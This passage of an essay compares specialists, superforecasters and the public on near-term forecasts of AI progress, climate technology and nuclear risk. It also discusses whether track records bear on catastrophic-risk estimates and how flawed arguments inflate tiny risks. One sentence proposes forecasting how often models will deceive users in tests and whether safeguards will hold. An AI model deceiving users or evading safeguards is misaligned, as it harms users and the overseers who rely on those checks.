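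Specialists did better in Tetlock's later work. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about things that change slowly, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers then recalculated the scores for imaginary histories. If Iran had built a bomb before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger, and if there had been a nuclear war, it would have disappeared. A score based on 25 years of real history can therefore depend heavily on whether a single event happened.

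### Early results from the 2022 tournament

The tournament that compared superforecasters with specialists in catastrophic risk asked 172 questions, some with early deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. The typical specialist and the typical superforecaster were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat educated members of the public. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

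Superforecasters and specialists tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across three written tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what AI achieved, while AI specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, specialists by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

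Individuals did not beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A common scoring method, which penalises the square of the error, barely distinguishes a good forecast of a rare disaster from a reckless one. If the true risk is 1% a year, always forecasting 1% gives an expected penalty of 0.0099 a year, and always forecasting zero gives 0.0100. The forecaster who says zero will also have the better score until the disaster happens.

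The tournament's nuclear question shows the same problem. Participants estimated the chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median estimates of 1.5% for 37 superforecasters and 2% for the four nuclear specialists who answered. Participants disagreed about how many relevant events had already happened, with some counting none and others counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one event or two. One team noted that these choices changed the estimate at least tenfold.

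The table applies the same odds calculation to several pairs of forecasts. A factor near 1 means events gave almost no reason to prefer one forecast over the other.

| Forecasts | What happened | Change in the odds for the higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack in ten years: 29% against 1% | No attack | × 0.72 |
| Nuclear explosion: 20% against 2% a year for 19 years | No explosion | × 0.02 |
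| Nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 by end of 2024: 2% against 1.5% | No such use | × 0.995 |
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad: 8.6% against 2.3% | Gold in July 2025 | × 3.7 |

We therefore learn more about the specialists and superforecasters from one mathematics competition than from the nuclear question. Multiplying the factors for all four AI results gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. That figure is too high because the four results are not independent, since better language models drove all of them, but together they still clearly favour the specialists' view.

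### AI forecasts since 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its AI panel, LEAP, to produce results like these regularly. When the panel launched in November 2025, the institute said it had recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. They answer new questions about once a month.

In a round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while people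 were still answering, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, that was already above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two.

The experts' longer forecasts implied a sharp slowdown. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, task lengths would have to double once every two and a half to three years, whereas they had been doubling almost twice a year since 2019. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it has not happened so far. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. If the length at 80% success grew at that rate after May, it reached eight hours in the autumn.

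The week in Faisal's title is not directly comparable with the panel's 3.4 hours unless both use the same success rate, since AI can complete much longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. Measurement has also become less reliable. In January, when the best model could do five-hour tasks half the time, Cotra predicted that the figure would reach about 24 hours by December. Within weeks a new model had scored about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Anyone who scores a forecast against such a number should allow for error in the measurement as well as in the forecast.

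A different group did better on some measures. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media, to forecast the end of 2025. Many were early in their careers. Half expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would be extremely bad, for example by causing extinction. The research group Epoch AI analysed their answers.

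| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
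| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's questions also came closer to catastrophic risk than those in most surveys. OpenAI rates how far its models could help someone create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give beginners meaningful help. The ratings for cybersecurity and for AI acting autonomously also rose, which forecasters had given chances of 60% and 65%. If the three rises were independent, these forecasts imply only a 12% chance of all three happening, which is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

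*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months took six to 18. Todd, who was on the forecasting panel LEAP, included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than those of most of the panel, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

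The worst miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, about 28 years ahead of that date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems. (These figures come from AI Impacts' long-delayed 2024 round, so at least some of its results are public after all, in a document on the group's website.)

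Todd's review is informal, he chose which forecasts to discuss, and he had argued that AI would advance quickly. But Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute found errors in the same direction, and the gaps are too large to explain by selection alone. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

### Does accuracy on near questions carry over to catastrophe?

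People who trust the more worried specialists can cite this record. AI specialists gave higher estimates of extinction risk than superforecasters and were more accurate about AI progress. AI Digest's respondents were more worried still, and their median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Anyone who thought catastrophe unlikely mainly because they expected AI to advance slowly now has much less reason to think so. Habits such as checking past trends and admitting mistakes should also help with eighty-year forecasts as well as two-year ones.

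However, the individual results do not show the connection. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 early questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly reports that, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. If the worried forecasters were simply better at forecasting, they should have been more accurate in these comparisons.

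The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because scores on a few dozen questions depend a lot on luck. Suppose lasting skill explains a quarter of the variation in people's scores. The observed correlation will then be the true one multiplied by the square root of 0.25, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is also about 0.15, so researchers could easily have missed a modest link between skill and beliefs about risk.

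A larger difficulty is that checking a forecast of AI progress tests only part of a forecast of catastrophe. Imagine a sceptic who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Her total risk estimate is 0.28%. After seeing the results of 2026, she raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, which nearly triples her total to 0.82%. She is still far from someone who thinks rapid progress would bring a 30% risk, because a mathematics score doesn't measure whether people will keep control of AI. Similarly, in the 2023 project with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants, even the best near-term questions would have closed very little of the gap between the two groups.

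Near-term records can therefore justify distrusting a particular step in someone's argument, such as an assumption of slow progress, but they are a poor reason to adopt another person's entire estimate. Questions more directly related to the catastrophe would be more useful. For pandemics, forecasters might be asked how many laboratory infections a country will record each year and how quickly its officials will contain them. For AI, they might be asked how often models will deceive their users in tests and whether each new safeguard will hold for its first month. Specialists who disagree about the catastrophe should often disagree about these questions too, and the answers would arrive in time to be useful.

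### When the reasoning behind a tiny risk may be wrong

Some risk estimates are so small that no track record could ever test them. If a report calculates that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world, a reader has to judge the reasoning instead. Ord and colleagues give a formula for this, which allows for the chance that the argument behind the number is wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

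P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument behind it has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is one in ten thousand if it does. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the total risk. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes only about one in a billion. The total is therefore about one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated figure.

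A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors, but most of those were slips in rounding or copying. Many such slips would not change a paper's conclusion, so the rate of flaws that matter is lower.

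An argument can fail in its underlying theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Ord and colleagues multiply the chances that each part is correct. If the chance of failure is one in 10,000 for the theory, one in 100 for the model and one in 1,000 for the calculation, the whole argument has about a 1.1% chance of failing. Most of that risk comes from the model, so a reviewer with limited time should check the model before rechecking the calculation.

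Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument can also mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If someone argues that catastrophe is 99% likely, but the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong and the risk would be 5% in that case, the overall risk is about 80%.

A second, independent argument helps a lot with another objection, that no risk could ever count as negligible because every argument might be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and rely on nothing in common, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example, the contribution from flawed reasoning drops to one in ten billion. Physicists assessing particle colliders can supplement their theoretical calculations with the observation that cosmic rays have struck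 the Earth at even higher energies for billions of years. A second argument gives much less protection if it shares a theory or data with the first.

The most serious objection is that people can only guess how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Nobody can calculate that probability from the argument, because it applies only when the argument fails. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand in their example, and the overall risk estimate changes almost in proportion to that guess.

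| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |

The formula is a poor way to produce a precise estimate, because a critic of a new technology can pick the top row, a defender can pick the bottom one, and the formula can't be used to settle who is right. But leaving the guess out does not avoid the problem. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, the total stays close to one in a billion only if the risk would be well under one in a million when the argument is flawed. Anyone who quotes the original figure as the real risk has to defend that second, conditional figure too.
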